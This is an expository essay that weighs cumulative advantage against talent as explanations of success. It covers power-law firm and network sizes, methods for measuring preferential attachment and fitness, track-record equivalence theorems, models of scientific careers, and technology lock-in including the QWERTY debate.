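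Suppose sellers' skill $q$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $a$, so that a fraction $e^{-ax}$ of them have skill above $x$. Each seller's sales are $e^{bq}$, and past sales have no effect. To sell more than $s$, a seller needs skill above $(\ln s)/b$. The share of sellers who do is therefore

$$P\left(q > \frac{\ln s}{b}\right) = e^{-a(\ln s)/b} = s^{-a/b}$$

This is a power law. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, one seller in 167 sells more than 100 times the minimum, and one in 2,150 sells more than 1,000 times the minimum. Simon's model with $\alpha = 0.1$, where all sellers are equally good, gives nearly the same figures (one in 160 and one in 2,000), so we would need a very large sample to tell the two markets apart by the sizes of their sellers.

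The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why sales might rise so steeply with skill. Several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding concert, so audiences prefer the better performer even if the difference is small. Recording and broadcasting also let one performer reach millions of people for little more than the cost of reaching a few. So slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals, without any help from past success. In the example above, if one seller sells 1,000 units, a seller with 10% more skill sells about 2,000.

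Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars could also emerge among equally talented performers, because people enjoy an artist more if they can discuss that artist with other fans. This is cumulative advantage, and it could produce the same earnings.

Rosen's theory doesn't require skill to be exponentially distributed or sales to be $e^{bq}$. If skill follows a bell curve instead, the same formula for sales gives a log-normal distribution, which also has a heavy tail. Skill has no natural unit, so we could fit any list of sizes by choosing a suitable relation between skill and sales. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the skill explanation too, unless someone has measured skill separately.

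### Random growth, age and mixed populations

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that firms' percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on their size. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether a firm grows or shrinks by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying these factors means adding their logarithms, so after many years the logarithm of size follows a bell curve and size itself is log-normal. The largest 1% of firms are at least 8 times the median size after 25 years and at least 70 times after 100 years.

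This distribution keeps widening and never becomes a power law. Kunegis and colleagues credit David Champernowne with showing, in 1953, that adding a minimum size to the process is enough to produce one. Suppose a firm doubles with probability one-third and halves with probability two-thirds, except that a firm already at the minimum stays there when it would have halved. In the long run, the number of firms moving up from each size to the next must equal the number moving back down. A third of the firms at one size move up and two-thirds of those at the next size move down, so each size has half as many firms as the one below it. The share of firms with at least $s$ times the minimum size is then $1/s$, which is known as Zipf's law.

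These firms have zero expected growth when they are above the minimum size. Firms at the minimum can't shrink, so they grow by a third on average. The smallest firms therefore have the fastest expected growth, yet firm sizes follow a power law.

Differences in age can also produce heavy-tailed sizes. Suppose every firm grows steadily at rate $g$ and has the same small chance $\delta$ per year of stopping for good. The time a firm spends growing then follows an exponential distribution, and the largest firms are the ones that happened to keep growing longest. The share of firms above size $s$ is $s^{-\delta/g}$, which is the skill formula with time in place of skill.

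A power law can also come from pooling populations that don't have one. Suppose sizes within each market follow an exponential distribution, so that only one firm in 22,000 is more than ten times its market's average. Let $\lambda$ be one divided by a market's average firm size, and suppose that $\lambda$ varies between markets, itself following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The share of all firms above size $s$ is then

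$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\,e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

About one firm in a thousand now has a size above 1,000. Something similar may happen on the web. Perc describes a study by Pennock and colleagues in which link counts followed a nearly pure power law across the whole web, but usually clustered around a typical value among pages in the same category.

### Whether random growth is cumulative advantage

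Gibrat's model is a borderline case of cumulative advantage. When firms grow on average, one with 1,000 customers can expect to gain more customers than one with 10, so size increases later gains. But both have the same expected percentage growth, so a firm twice as large as its rival can expect to stay about twice as large. The same is true of nodes in the Barabási–Albert network, so this isn't a good reason to exclude Gibrat's model but not the network.

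The more important difference is that under preferential attachment, luck averages out as a competitor grows, but in Gibrat's model it doesn't. Under preferential attachment, each unit attracts new ones separately, so a firm with 10,000 customers and 10% expected growth gains 1,000 customers, give or take about 32. In Gibrat's model, one random factor applies to the entire firm. If that factor typically moves growth by 20 percentage points, the same firm gains 1,000 customers, give or take 2,000.

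Early luck therefore matters much less in Gibrat's model. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the first few draws largely determine the final proportions, but in Gibrat's model each year contributes equally to the variance of log size, so the first year of a century accounts for only 1% of it. The dominant firm still owes its position to luck, but its size doesn't make bad luck next year any less likely.

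We can test this difference by checking whether larger competitors grow more steadily. Perc reports that Rozenfeld and colleagues found that larger cities do, contrary to Gibrat's law, and attributed it to correlations between the growth of different places. Citation growth is less steady than simple preferential attachment implies. Under that model, the number of new citations among papers with the same number of existing citations should have a variance about equal to its mean, but Golosovsky reports a variance more than twice the mean. Differences in fitness or shocks that affect a whole paper at once could explain the excess.

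### Testing for a power law

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recalls that researchers used to plot sizes on logarithmic scales and call the distribution a power law if the plot looked straight enough. A log-normal distribution can easily look straight too. In the Gibrat example after 100 years, the curve bends only gently, with a slope corresponding to an exponent of 1.7 at ten times the median size and 2.4 at a hundred times.

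Clauset, Shalizi and Newman introduced a more rigorous procedure in 2009. It starts by finding the minimum size, $k_{\min}$, above which a power law fits best, and discards everything smaller. If $n$ competitors remain, with sizes $k_i$, the estimated exponent is

$$\hat\gamma = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(k_i/k_{\min})}$$

with a small adjustment when sizes are whole numbers. The next step is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and see how far each one strays from it by chance. If fewer than 10% stray as far as the real data, the researcher rejects the power law. Finally, the researcher fits other distributions, such as the log-normal, to the same data and compares them. When few competitors remain above $k_{\min}$, passing this test means little, because a small sample rarely contains enough information to reject anything.

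In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied these methods to 928 networks. ("Scale-free" usually means that the numbers of links follow a power law.) Many of the data sets contained several networks, such as one of incoming and one of outgoing links. A power law was plausible for at least half of these networks in only 29% of data sets, and only 4% met the strictest standard. The log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest.

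The choice of networks affects these percentages. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of the collection, and none of them were scale-free. Without them, the 29% rises to 40%. The strictest standard is also hard to meet. It requires an exponent between 2 and 3, while the Barabási–Albert model has an exponent of exactly 3, so an estimate from a network grown by that model could easily fall outside the range. It also requires a power law in almost all of the networks in a data set, but if every newcomer makes the same number of links, only the incoming links can follow a power law. When Broido and Clauset counted a data set if at least one of its networks qualified, the share in the top category rose from 4% to 18%.

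Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that real data never follow a pure power law. They allow any deviation that leaves the tail exponent unchanged, and conclude that scale-free networks are "definitely not as rare". Even the simplest growth model deviates from a pure power law. In the Barabási–Albert network with one link per newcomer, the fraction of nodes with $k$ links is $4/[k(k+1)(k+2)]$. Going from 1 link to 2 divides this fraction by 4, and going from 10 to 20 divides it by 7. Doubling the number of links divides it by about 8, as an exponent of 3 requires, only when $k$ is very large.

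Others replied to Broido and Clauset that "scale-free" describes what a network would approach if it grew forever. Holme concludes that the two camps are discussing different things, an ideal limit and real, finite networks. He adds that most of his colleagues had already accepted that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters much more than whether it is exactly a power law.

Researchers were still working on the tests in 2026. *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026) tries to apply the idea of a limit to finite data by taking random samples of a quarter, half and three-quarters of a network's nodes and checking whether their distributions match that of the whole network after rescaling. In November, *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reported that choosing $k_{\min}$ automatically, as the 2009 procedure does, leaves a bias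 in the fits.

Better tests of this kind still wouldn't separate skill from luck, because skill alone can produce a power law and strong feedback doesn't always produce one. Golosovsky reports that when appeal fades with age as $1/\tau^{\nu}$, linear feedback gives a power law only if $\nu$ is below 1. The appeal of scientific papers and patents fades faster than that. Broido and Clauset call a network's distribution of links weak evidence about how it grew. They accept that preferential attachment operates in scientific citations, where researchers have other evidence for it.

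### Measuring how gains depend on size

Records of growth are more informative. Researchers count each competitor's links at one date and the new links it gains by a later date, then estimate the feedback strength from how the gains depend on the initial count. Jeong, Néda and Barabási made the first direct measurements in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks* and found that gains rose with size in all four networks they studied. Perc collected the estimates below from their work and later studies.

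| What competitors gain | Estimated feedback strength (β) |
|---|---|
| Sexual partners, in a Norwegian survey | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Scientific co-authors | 0.76 to 1.04 |
| Film co-stars | 0.81 |
| Citations to physics papers | 0.95 to 1.3 |
| Connections between the networks that form the internet | 1.05 |

Feedback seems weaker where each new link takes up a person's time, as a collaboration does but a citation to their paper does not. In one study of co-authorship, researchers' chances of gaining another collaborator rose in proportion to the number they already had, but only up to about 150 collaborators in physics and 600 in biomedicine.

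Small differences between these estimates don't mean much. The lowest co-authorship estimate, 0.76, rose to 0.85 when the researchers shuffled the order of events within each time window, and to 0.88 when they reversed it. This uncertainty matters because a worse competitor can win permanently at 1.1 but not at 0.9.

Kunegis and colleagues measured feedback in 47 online networks and found it sublinear in 70% of them. The exponent was below 1 for ratings, messages, tags and social ties, and above 1 for all the Wikipedias and for interactions such as listening to a song. These categories are informative, but the individual values depend on how the method treats competitors that gained nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so they added 0.1 to every gain, which makes one new link count eleven times as much as none.

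Growth records are also a problem for the pure feedback model. In Price's model, the exponent of the size distribution is $2 + K_0/c$, where $c$ is the average number of references per paper and $K_0$ is the constant that allows uncited papers to get their first citation. Golosovsky reports that direct measurements put $K_0$ at about 1. If papers have ten references each, the exponent should then be 2.1, but he puts the exponent of most measured networks at around 3. The measured feedback therefore can't explain the sizes without another factor, such as fitness or ageing.

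### Fitness mistaken for feedback

Differences in fitness can inflate estimates like these. Golosovsky shows mathematically why his simulated nodes, which had no feedback, seemed to follow preferential attachment. Suppose each paper attracts citations at its own constant rate, whatever it has received so far, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten a year. A paper with $K$ citations after one year can then expect

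$$\frac{10}{11}(K+1)$$

more in the second. A paper with 10 citations can expect 10 more, and one with 32 can expect 30 more. The estimated feedback is almost exactly linear, but the true feedback is zero.

Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, tried to separate feedback from fitness. Using posts on Facebook users' walls from 2007 to 2009, they estimated each user's fitness together with the effect of earlier posts on new ones. The estimated feedback strength was about 0.43, lower than when they ignored fitness. Users' fitness also accounted for more of the difference in new posts than their initial number of posts did.

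Even the Facebook estimate of 0.43 may be too high. *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks* tests a similar method on synthetic networks that resemble US air traffic. The method estimated a feedback strength of 0.43 when the true value was 0, and only 0.67 when it was 0.8. Real flights from 2015 to 2019 gave 0.49, which suggests a true value of about 0.2. This correction may not apply to Facebook, and Pham and colleagues' method recovered the true feedback accurately in their own simulations. But estimates from methods designed to separate fitness from feedback can evidently still mix the two.

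Other omitted factors can also change the estimate. Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to grow a graph*, examined 20,000 new links on the photo-sharing site Flickr, treating each as a choice between the person followed and 24 others picked at random. At first, the estimated feedback strength was 1.15. It fell to 0.72 when they accounted for whether the chooser already followed one of that person's followers, and to 0.54 with a finer measure of distance in the network.

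These estimates imply opposite outcomes for a user with a 10% edge whose rival has twice as many followers. At a strength of 1.15, the rival would almost certainly stay ahead forever if both already had many followers. At 0.54, the better user would eventually have 23% more followers than the rival.

The lower estimates probably leave out some feedback, though. Someone with many followers is two steps away from more people, so closeness in the network partly results from popularity. Golosovsky describes a model in which newcomers link to a random node and then copy some of its links. The model includes no preference for popular nodes, but nodes still gain links in proportion to those they have. This is cumulative advantage, even though Overgoor and colleagues' estimates would attribute much of it to closeness.

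In citations, by contrast, leaving out a factor made feedback look weaker. When Overgoor and colleagues accounted for age in a network of 459,000 climatology papers, feedback looked stronger and about linear. Older papers have more citations but have lost some of their appeal, so ignoring age understates how much existing citations help a paper attract new ones.

The experiments with randomised donations and petition signatures avoid these problems. They implied feedback strengths of about 0.5 and 0.2, lower than nearly all the estimates in the table. But they covered much smaller counts and different kinds of contest, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

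## Whether track records can separate talent from luck

Differences in fitness can look like feedback when researchers measure growth over a short period. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that records of success have the same problem however long they are, so even thirty years of continued success does not by itself show that someone has talent.

They compare two kinds of model. In a talent model, each outcome $Y_n$ depends on a person's fixed talent $T$ and some fresh luck $X_n$. In a purely path-dependent model, nobody has any talent, and each outcome depends on the earlier outcomes and fresh luck:

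$$Y_n = f(T, X_n) \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y_n = g_n(Y_1, \dots, Y_{n-1}, X_n)$$

For every talent model, there is a path-dependent model that gives every possible history exactly the same probability.

### How the twins work

The simplest twins are the Pólya urn and the earlier example of scientists whose fixed talents are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of those scientists is like a coin with an unknown bias $p$, so a particular sequence with $k$ successes in $n$ attempts has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Averaging this over all values of $p$ gives

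$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

which is the urn's formula. The two also agree at every step. After $k$ successes in $n$ draws, the urn holds $k+1$ winning balls out of $n+2$, so the chance of another success is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Someone watching the coin without knowing its bias should give the same odds, because each success is evidence that $p$ is high. After three successes in a row, the chance of a fourth is 80% in both cases. In the urn, the first three successes caused this high chance, while with the coin they only revealed it.

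The same construction works for any talent model. One calculates the chance of each possible next outcome given the record so far, then builds a process in which the record itself determines those chances.

Finding a talent model that matches a given path-dependent model is slightly harder. If talent is fixed, every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely, so a fixed-talent model can match a path-dependent one only if the path-dependent model also has this property. The Pólya urn does, but an urn with superlinear feedback doesn't. If the effect of talent can change over time, however, every path-dependent model has a matching talent model. For example, suppose each success raises a person's rate of further successes by a fixed amount. Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that the records would look the same if people instead differed in their starting rates and all the rates grew by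 the same percentage each year. A career that speeds up therefore doesn't prove that earlier successes caused later ones.

There are also hybrids with any mixture of talent and path dependence, so records alone can't even tell us what share of success is due to talent. (The hidden variable in a twin may also be a strange sort of talent. The theorem doesn't require that having more of it makes success more likely.)

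Gelastopoulos and colleagues use Music Lab's independent group to demonstrate the problem. They fitted a Pólya urn model in which all 48 songs start equal and each download adds about 0.3 balls for that song. The model matched the songs' download shares very well in all four quarters of the data, although nobody in that group could see earlier downloads.

### Data that break the tie

The urn and the biased coin produce statistically identical track records, but an experimenter can tell them apart by intervening. Adding one winning ball to a new urn, which holds one winning and one losing ball, raises the chance of success on the next draw from 50% to 67%. Giving someone with a biased coin an undeserved success doesn't change the coin. Rerunning history would also distinguish them, because a new run of the urn can settle at any success rate, while the same coin always settles at the same rate.

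Track records can't distinguish talent from cumulative advantage on their own, though they can sometimes rule out both, if past success doesn't predict later success at all. Music Lab's parallel worlds, experiments that give people early success at random, and comparisons of applicants just above and below funding cut-offs are therefore better evidence than any number of ordinary careers. Without such data, researchers have to add assumptions, for example that talent never changes.

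### A stable factor in scientific careers

The best-known attempt to separate talent from luck in careers is *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016). The study covered 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Papers published after the most cited one had no more citations on average than those published before it.

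If all papers drew their impact from the same lottery, scientists would differ only in how many papers they wrote. But some scientists' papers were consistently more cited than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed the Q-model, in which a paper's citations are

$$c_{10} = Q\,p$$

where $Q$ is fixed for each scientist and $p$ is that paper's luck. They estimated that the logarithm of $Q$ has a variance of 0.21 and the logarithm of $p$ a variance of 0.93. A paper one standard deviation luckier than average therefore has about 2.6 times as many citations, while a scientist one standard deviation above average in $Q$ gets about 1.6 times as many per paper.

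Whether luck or $Q$ matters more depends on how many papers we look at. $Q$ accounts for 18% of the variance in log citations for a single paper. Luck averages out over a career, so $Q$ accounts for 82% of the variance in average log citations across 20 papers.

The factor also seems fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, estimates from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would explain. However, forecasts were less accurate than the model implies. It used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% expected if the model described the uncertainty correctly.

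The random timing of the biggest hit is compatible with cumulative advantage, even though cumulative advantage should make a famous paper help the papers that follow it. The Q-model has a path-dependent counterpart with the same random timing. In this counterpart, all scientists start equal, and the expected log impact of a scientist's next paper is the average of the log impacts of all their earlier papers and a shared starting value. With the estimates above, the starting value counts as $0.93/0.21 \approx 4.4$ papers. Luck in the first four or five papers then determines about half of the lasting differences between scientists, and luck in the first 40 determines about nine-tenths.

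In this twin model, each success helps later papers, yet the biggest hit is equally likely to come at any point in a career because every ordering of the same papers has the same probability. Gelastopoulos and colleagues consider the Q-model simpler, since its twin needs the random variation between papers to shrink slightly over a career, for no obvious reason. That is a reasonable ground for preferring the Q-model, but it doesn't show which model is correct.

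### Reading the factor as ability

Sinatra and colleagues describe $Q$ as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but acknowledge that it could reflect education, institution, gender or the size of the field. The mathematics would be the same whichever of these $Q$ reflects.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) offers an explanation for strong track records that doesn't involve talent. In its simulation, scientists copy citations from recent papers, and are more likely to copy a citation if its author already has many. Talent plays no role. In over half of the runs with 1,000 scientists who wrote 25 papers each, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations were independent of the author, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

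Simkin also found an error in the 2016 paper's comparison between the Q-model and the pure lottery. Sinatra and colleagues had averaged over the wrong variable when calculating how well the lottery predicts a scientist's top paper from the rest of their work. After he corrected this, the Q-model still fit better, but by much less.

His evidence from mathematics prizes is mixed. Only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize are on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, isn't among them. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on the list, compared with 27% of the prizewinners, so citations are related to mathematical achievement.

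*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) examines hot streaks, in which a person's best works come close together. A constant factor, such as fixed talent, also can't explain this clustering. It could come from a temporary rise in ability, or from one success helping the next.

### Careers in open-source software

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, applied these ideas to programmers who publish packages on GitHub. They measured a package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it within five years. The timing of a programmer's biggest hit was again almost random. On average, it came 55% of the way through a career, compared with the 56% expected by chance.

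They then measured the correlation between the impacts of two works $k$ positions apart in a career, and fitted it with

$$r(k) = A + B\rho^k$$

The constant $A$ represents a stable personal factor, and the second term represents momentum, which fades as works get further apart because $\rho$ is below 1. They estimated $A$ at 0.25 and reported that the stable factor accounts for about a fifth of the persistence in impact.

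That figure is probably too low for the comparison it is meant to describe. It is $A/(A+B)$, the stable share for works zero positions apart, where their estimates give a fitted correlation of about 1.3, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. For neighbouring works, the share is $A/(A+B\rho)$. Since $\rho$ was never above 0.68 in their analyses, the share is at least a quarter for neighbouring works and at least half for works four positions apart.

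The data also have a gap between January 2020 and August 2022, which Ibrahim and Zaki filled by interpolation. When they left that period out, the reported fifth rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. These results make it fairly clear that a stable factor exists, but not how important it is.

The equivalence theorem limits what we can conclude from the split. A constant correlation could come from early luck, as it does in the twin of the Q-model, and a fading one could come from skills that change. Ibrahim and Zaki call the stable factor "positional advantage" instead of ability because it includes visibility and a programmer's place in the network of packages. They detected no change in its importance after ChatGPT's release, but the comparison covered only 421 people and could have missed a large shift.

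### A simulation in which the most talented rarely win

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulates 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and everyone starts with 10 units of capital. Lucky and unlucky events are equally common and move around at random. An unlucky event halves a person's capital. A lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent, and otherwise does nothing.

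In one typical run of the simulation, the richest person had a talent of 0.61 and ended with 2,560 units, while the most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than 1 unit. In 100 runs, someone with a talent above 0.8 came first only three times. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent for reaching the very top.

But only 2.3% of the population has talent above 0.8. Pluchino and colleagues also ran the simulation 10,000 times and found that the winners' talents roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The table uses this curve to compare the winners with the population.

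| Talent | Share of population | Share of winners | Chance of winning relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 16% | 3% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 34% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 34% | 41% | 1.2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 14% | 29% | 2.1 |
| Above 0.8 | 2% | 7% | 3.1 |

A person's chance of coming first rises steadily with talent, but the typical winner is only moderately talented because moderately talented people far outnumber very talented ones. Pluchino and colleagues give this explanation, but they also wrongly treat the small number of very talented winners as proof that luck matters more than talent.

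The simulation's rules guarantee that luck dominates. In the typical run, people met 1.35 lucky events on average. An extra standard deviation of talent therefore added about 0.14 doublings over a career, while one extra lucky event added 0.6 doublings for the average person. Talent can't prevent bad luck or bring more opportunities, and even someone with perfect talent would, on average, have as many halvings as doublings. If talent varied more, or also protected people from bad luck, the most talented would win more often.

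*Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) simulates a dice game in which players follow different strategies. Winners were luckier than losers, but players with better strategies could stay successful through long runs of bad luck, while those with the weakest strategy needed a lucky streak to win.

Pluchino and colleagues also use their simulation to argue for spreading research money evenly. Dividing 8,000 units equally among everyone over 40 years raised the share of talented people who finished with more than their initial 10 units from 32% to 69%. Giving all 8,000 to the most successful 10% raised that share only to 34%. But this measure favours small gifts to everyone. In the typical run, about 16% of people met no events, so they finished with exactly 10 units, and any gift would make them count as successes.

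### Why the very top can be less able than the next tier

In Pluchino's simulation, richer people are still more talented on average, but in other contests average talent can fall at the very top. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu gave a reason in their 2012 paper *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. If some competitors depend on luck more than others, an extreme result suggests that the competitor is one of the more luck-dependent ones.

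Suppose performance is skill plus luck, and skill has a standard deviation of 1. Luck also has a standard deviation of 1 for nine-tenths of competitors, but feedback amplifies it to 3 for the other tenth.

| Performance | Chance that feedback amplified luck | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.74 |

In this example, the competitors who scored 5 are less skilled on average than those who scored 2. If everyone in it were equally exposed to luck, a higher score would always mean higher average skill. Higher scores are therefore misleading about skill mainly when we compare people across different contests, or when feedback helps some competitors far more than others.

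Average quality can also dip at middling levels of success. In *When reinforcing processes generate an outcome-quality dip*, Denrell and Liu (2021) show that under strong feedback, moderately popular products can be worse than unpopular ones. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a product's score is its quality plus a lucky boost of 4 that half of all products get. A product that scores 3 almost certainly got the boost and is below average in quality, while one that scores 1 almost certainly didn't and is above average.

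The path to success can be informative too. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) argues that success after an early failure is especially impressive if early failure harms weak competitors more than strong ones. But surviving many rounds of selection isn't always a good sign. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) describes a simple model in which the average skill of the survivors first rises and then falls as selection continues.

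Data on real earnings provide some evidence that ability plateaus at high wages. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. According to the abstract, as reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

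This fits Denrell and Liu's explanation, but we would also see it if the best-paid jobs rewarded other abilities. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covered only men in Sweden and measured only cognitive skills. The plateau is also disputed. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top, both for earnings at a given level of ability and for ability at a given level of earnings.

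### How much data a fitness estimate needs

Even if we knew that a contest followed the urn formula, we would need a lot of data to estimate fitness. Jiang and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the mean squared error of any unbiased estimate. For two competitors with fitnesses of 1 and 2 who start with one unit each, they calculate limits of 105 and 59 after one step. The typical errors would be at least about 10 and 8, several times the fitnesses themselves.

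These two figures mean little separately, because the outcome depends only on their ratio. Fitnesses of 10 and 20 give the same odds as 1 and 2. But the ratio is also very uncertain. By the same kind of bound, the standard error of its logarithm is at least 2.1, which is a factor of eight in either direction. Suppose instead we know that one of two competitors has a 10% edge, but not which. If they start level and one wins the first unit, the chance that it is the better one rises only from 50% to 52.4%.

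After $n$ units, the standard error of $\ln r$ is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$. A 10% edge is therefore two standard errors from zero only after about 1,800 units, even if the competitors stay close in size. It takes about 5,000 units if the worse competitor stays about ten times as large as the better one, because the winner of each unit is then easier to predict and so less informative.

These figures also assume that we know the feedback strength. If we don't, the odds that the better competitor wins the next unit satisfy

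$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \ln r + \beta \ln\frac{X}{Y}$$

Suppose one competitor stays about twice as large as its rival and wins 2.2 units for every one the rival wins. The leader could have a 10% edge under linear feedback, no edge with a feedback strength of 1.14, or 2.2 times the rival's fitness with no feedback. Telling these apart requires seeing how the odds change when the size ratio changes. Without its head start, the leader would keep the same odds if there were no feedback, but would have even odds of winning the next unit if it had no edge.

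## Technology standards and platforms

Fitness and feedback are even harder to separate for technologies than for careers, because a technology's popularity can be part of its quality. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains. Economists call this a network effect, and it can make feedback much stronger than it was among Music Lab's songs.

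### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of existing users, and $v$ the value that each existing user adds for the next one. If A's supporters value its own features by an extra $g_A$, and B's supporters value B's by an extra $g_B$, then A's supporters switch to B when

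$$v\,(n_B - n_A) > g_A$$

and B's supporters switch to A when

$$v\,(n_A - n_B) > g_B$$

(Arthur also lets the two types differ in how much they value other users.)

At first, all newcomers follow their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. Eventually, this random drift puts one technology so far ahead that even newcomers who prefer the other choose it. From then on, every newcomer chooses the leader, as in a superlinear urn. If other users added no value, the shares would approach 50–50 instead.

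Suppose $v = 1$, $g_A = 29.5$ and $g_B = 9.5$. B's supporters switch to A once A leads by 10, while A's supporters switch to B only once B leads by 30. A therefore wins with probability $30/(10+30)$, or 75%, and the contest takes 300 adoptions on average. In the other 25% of cases everyone ends up choosing B, although people would be better off on average if everyone chose A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* emphasises that the order of arrival alone can decide the outcome. If the two types of supporter arrived alternately, nobody would switch.

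An inferior technology can also win without luck. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for each existing user, and technology B is worth 5 plus 2 for each existing user. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after that picks A too. After 100 people have chosen, A is worth 110 to the next person, but B would have been worth 205 if they had all chosen it.

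This mistake would have been cheap to prevent. Payments of 5, 3 and 1 would have been just enough to get the first three people to choose B, and the fourth would have chosen it unpaid. Once A has 100 users, the same strategy costs about 2,800. This increase fits Arthur's conclusion that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in. It also suggests that a company that owns the better technology and knows how good it will become has a strong reason to act early.

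The model proves that inferior outcomes are possible, but not that they are common. It assumes that a technology's value keeps growing without limit as it gains users. If extra users stop adding value beyond some number, two technologies can both grow past that number and keep their own supporters.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs had no typebars to jam. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

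David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which developed on Remington's machines in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Other manufacturers adopted that layout because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists couldn't easily relearn theirs. David concludes that the industry standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s with the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. Retraining typists on it reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

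Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study is a weak basis for David's claim. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that it was conducted and written up by Dvorak himself, who stood to earn licence fees from his patent. A 1956 US government study of 20 typists found that those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and advised against adopting it. The sample is too small to show that QWERTY is better, but the study makes a large advantage for Dvorak less plausible.

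Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY's early success was no accident. The original machine jammed when a typist struck neighbouring typebars in quick succession. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have involved 146 such pairs of letters on QWERTY and 2,358 on Dvorak's layout. This shows that Sholes solved the jamming problem well, but not that QWERTY deserved to beat its actual rivals, since Dvorak's layout didn't exist yet and machines without typebars didn't need the solution.

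Galbraith and Kay count QWERTY's survival as evidence that it isn't locked in, because computer users can now change their layout in software. But software doesn't remove the need to retrain, which was the obstacle David emphasised. In 1985 he doubted that people would often use the Apple IIc's built-in switch to Dvorak.

QWERTY probably persists partly because people have already learned it, but nobody has good evidence that it shut out a much better keyboard. Galbraith and Kay cite an analysis of finger movements in which Dvorak came out slightly ahead. If Dvorak's advantage is that small, beginners might do a little better with it, but experienced typists could be right not to switch.

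### Quality and market leadership in software

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) examined how often better products overtook market leaders in 19 markets, mostly for personal computer software in the 1980s and 1990s. Two raters converted reviews in computer magazines into quality scores out of 10.

Market leaders lasted only 3.8 years on average. In 30 of the 34 cases (88%) where one brand overtook another in market share, the brand that moved ahead had become the higher-quality one that year or in the few years before, or already was. New leaders reached the top an average of 2.2 years after overtaking in quality.

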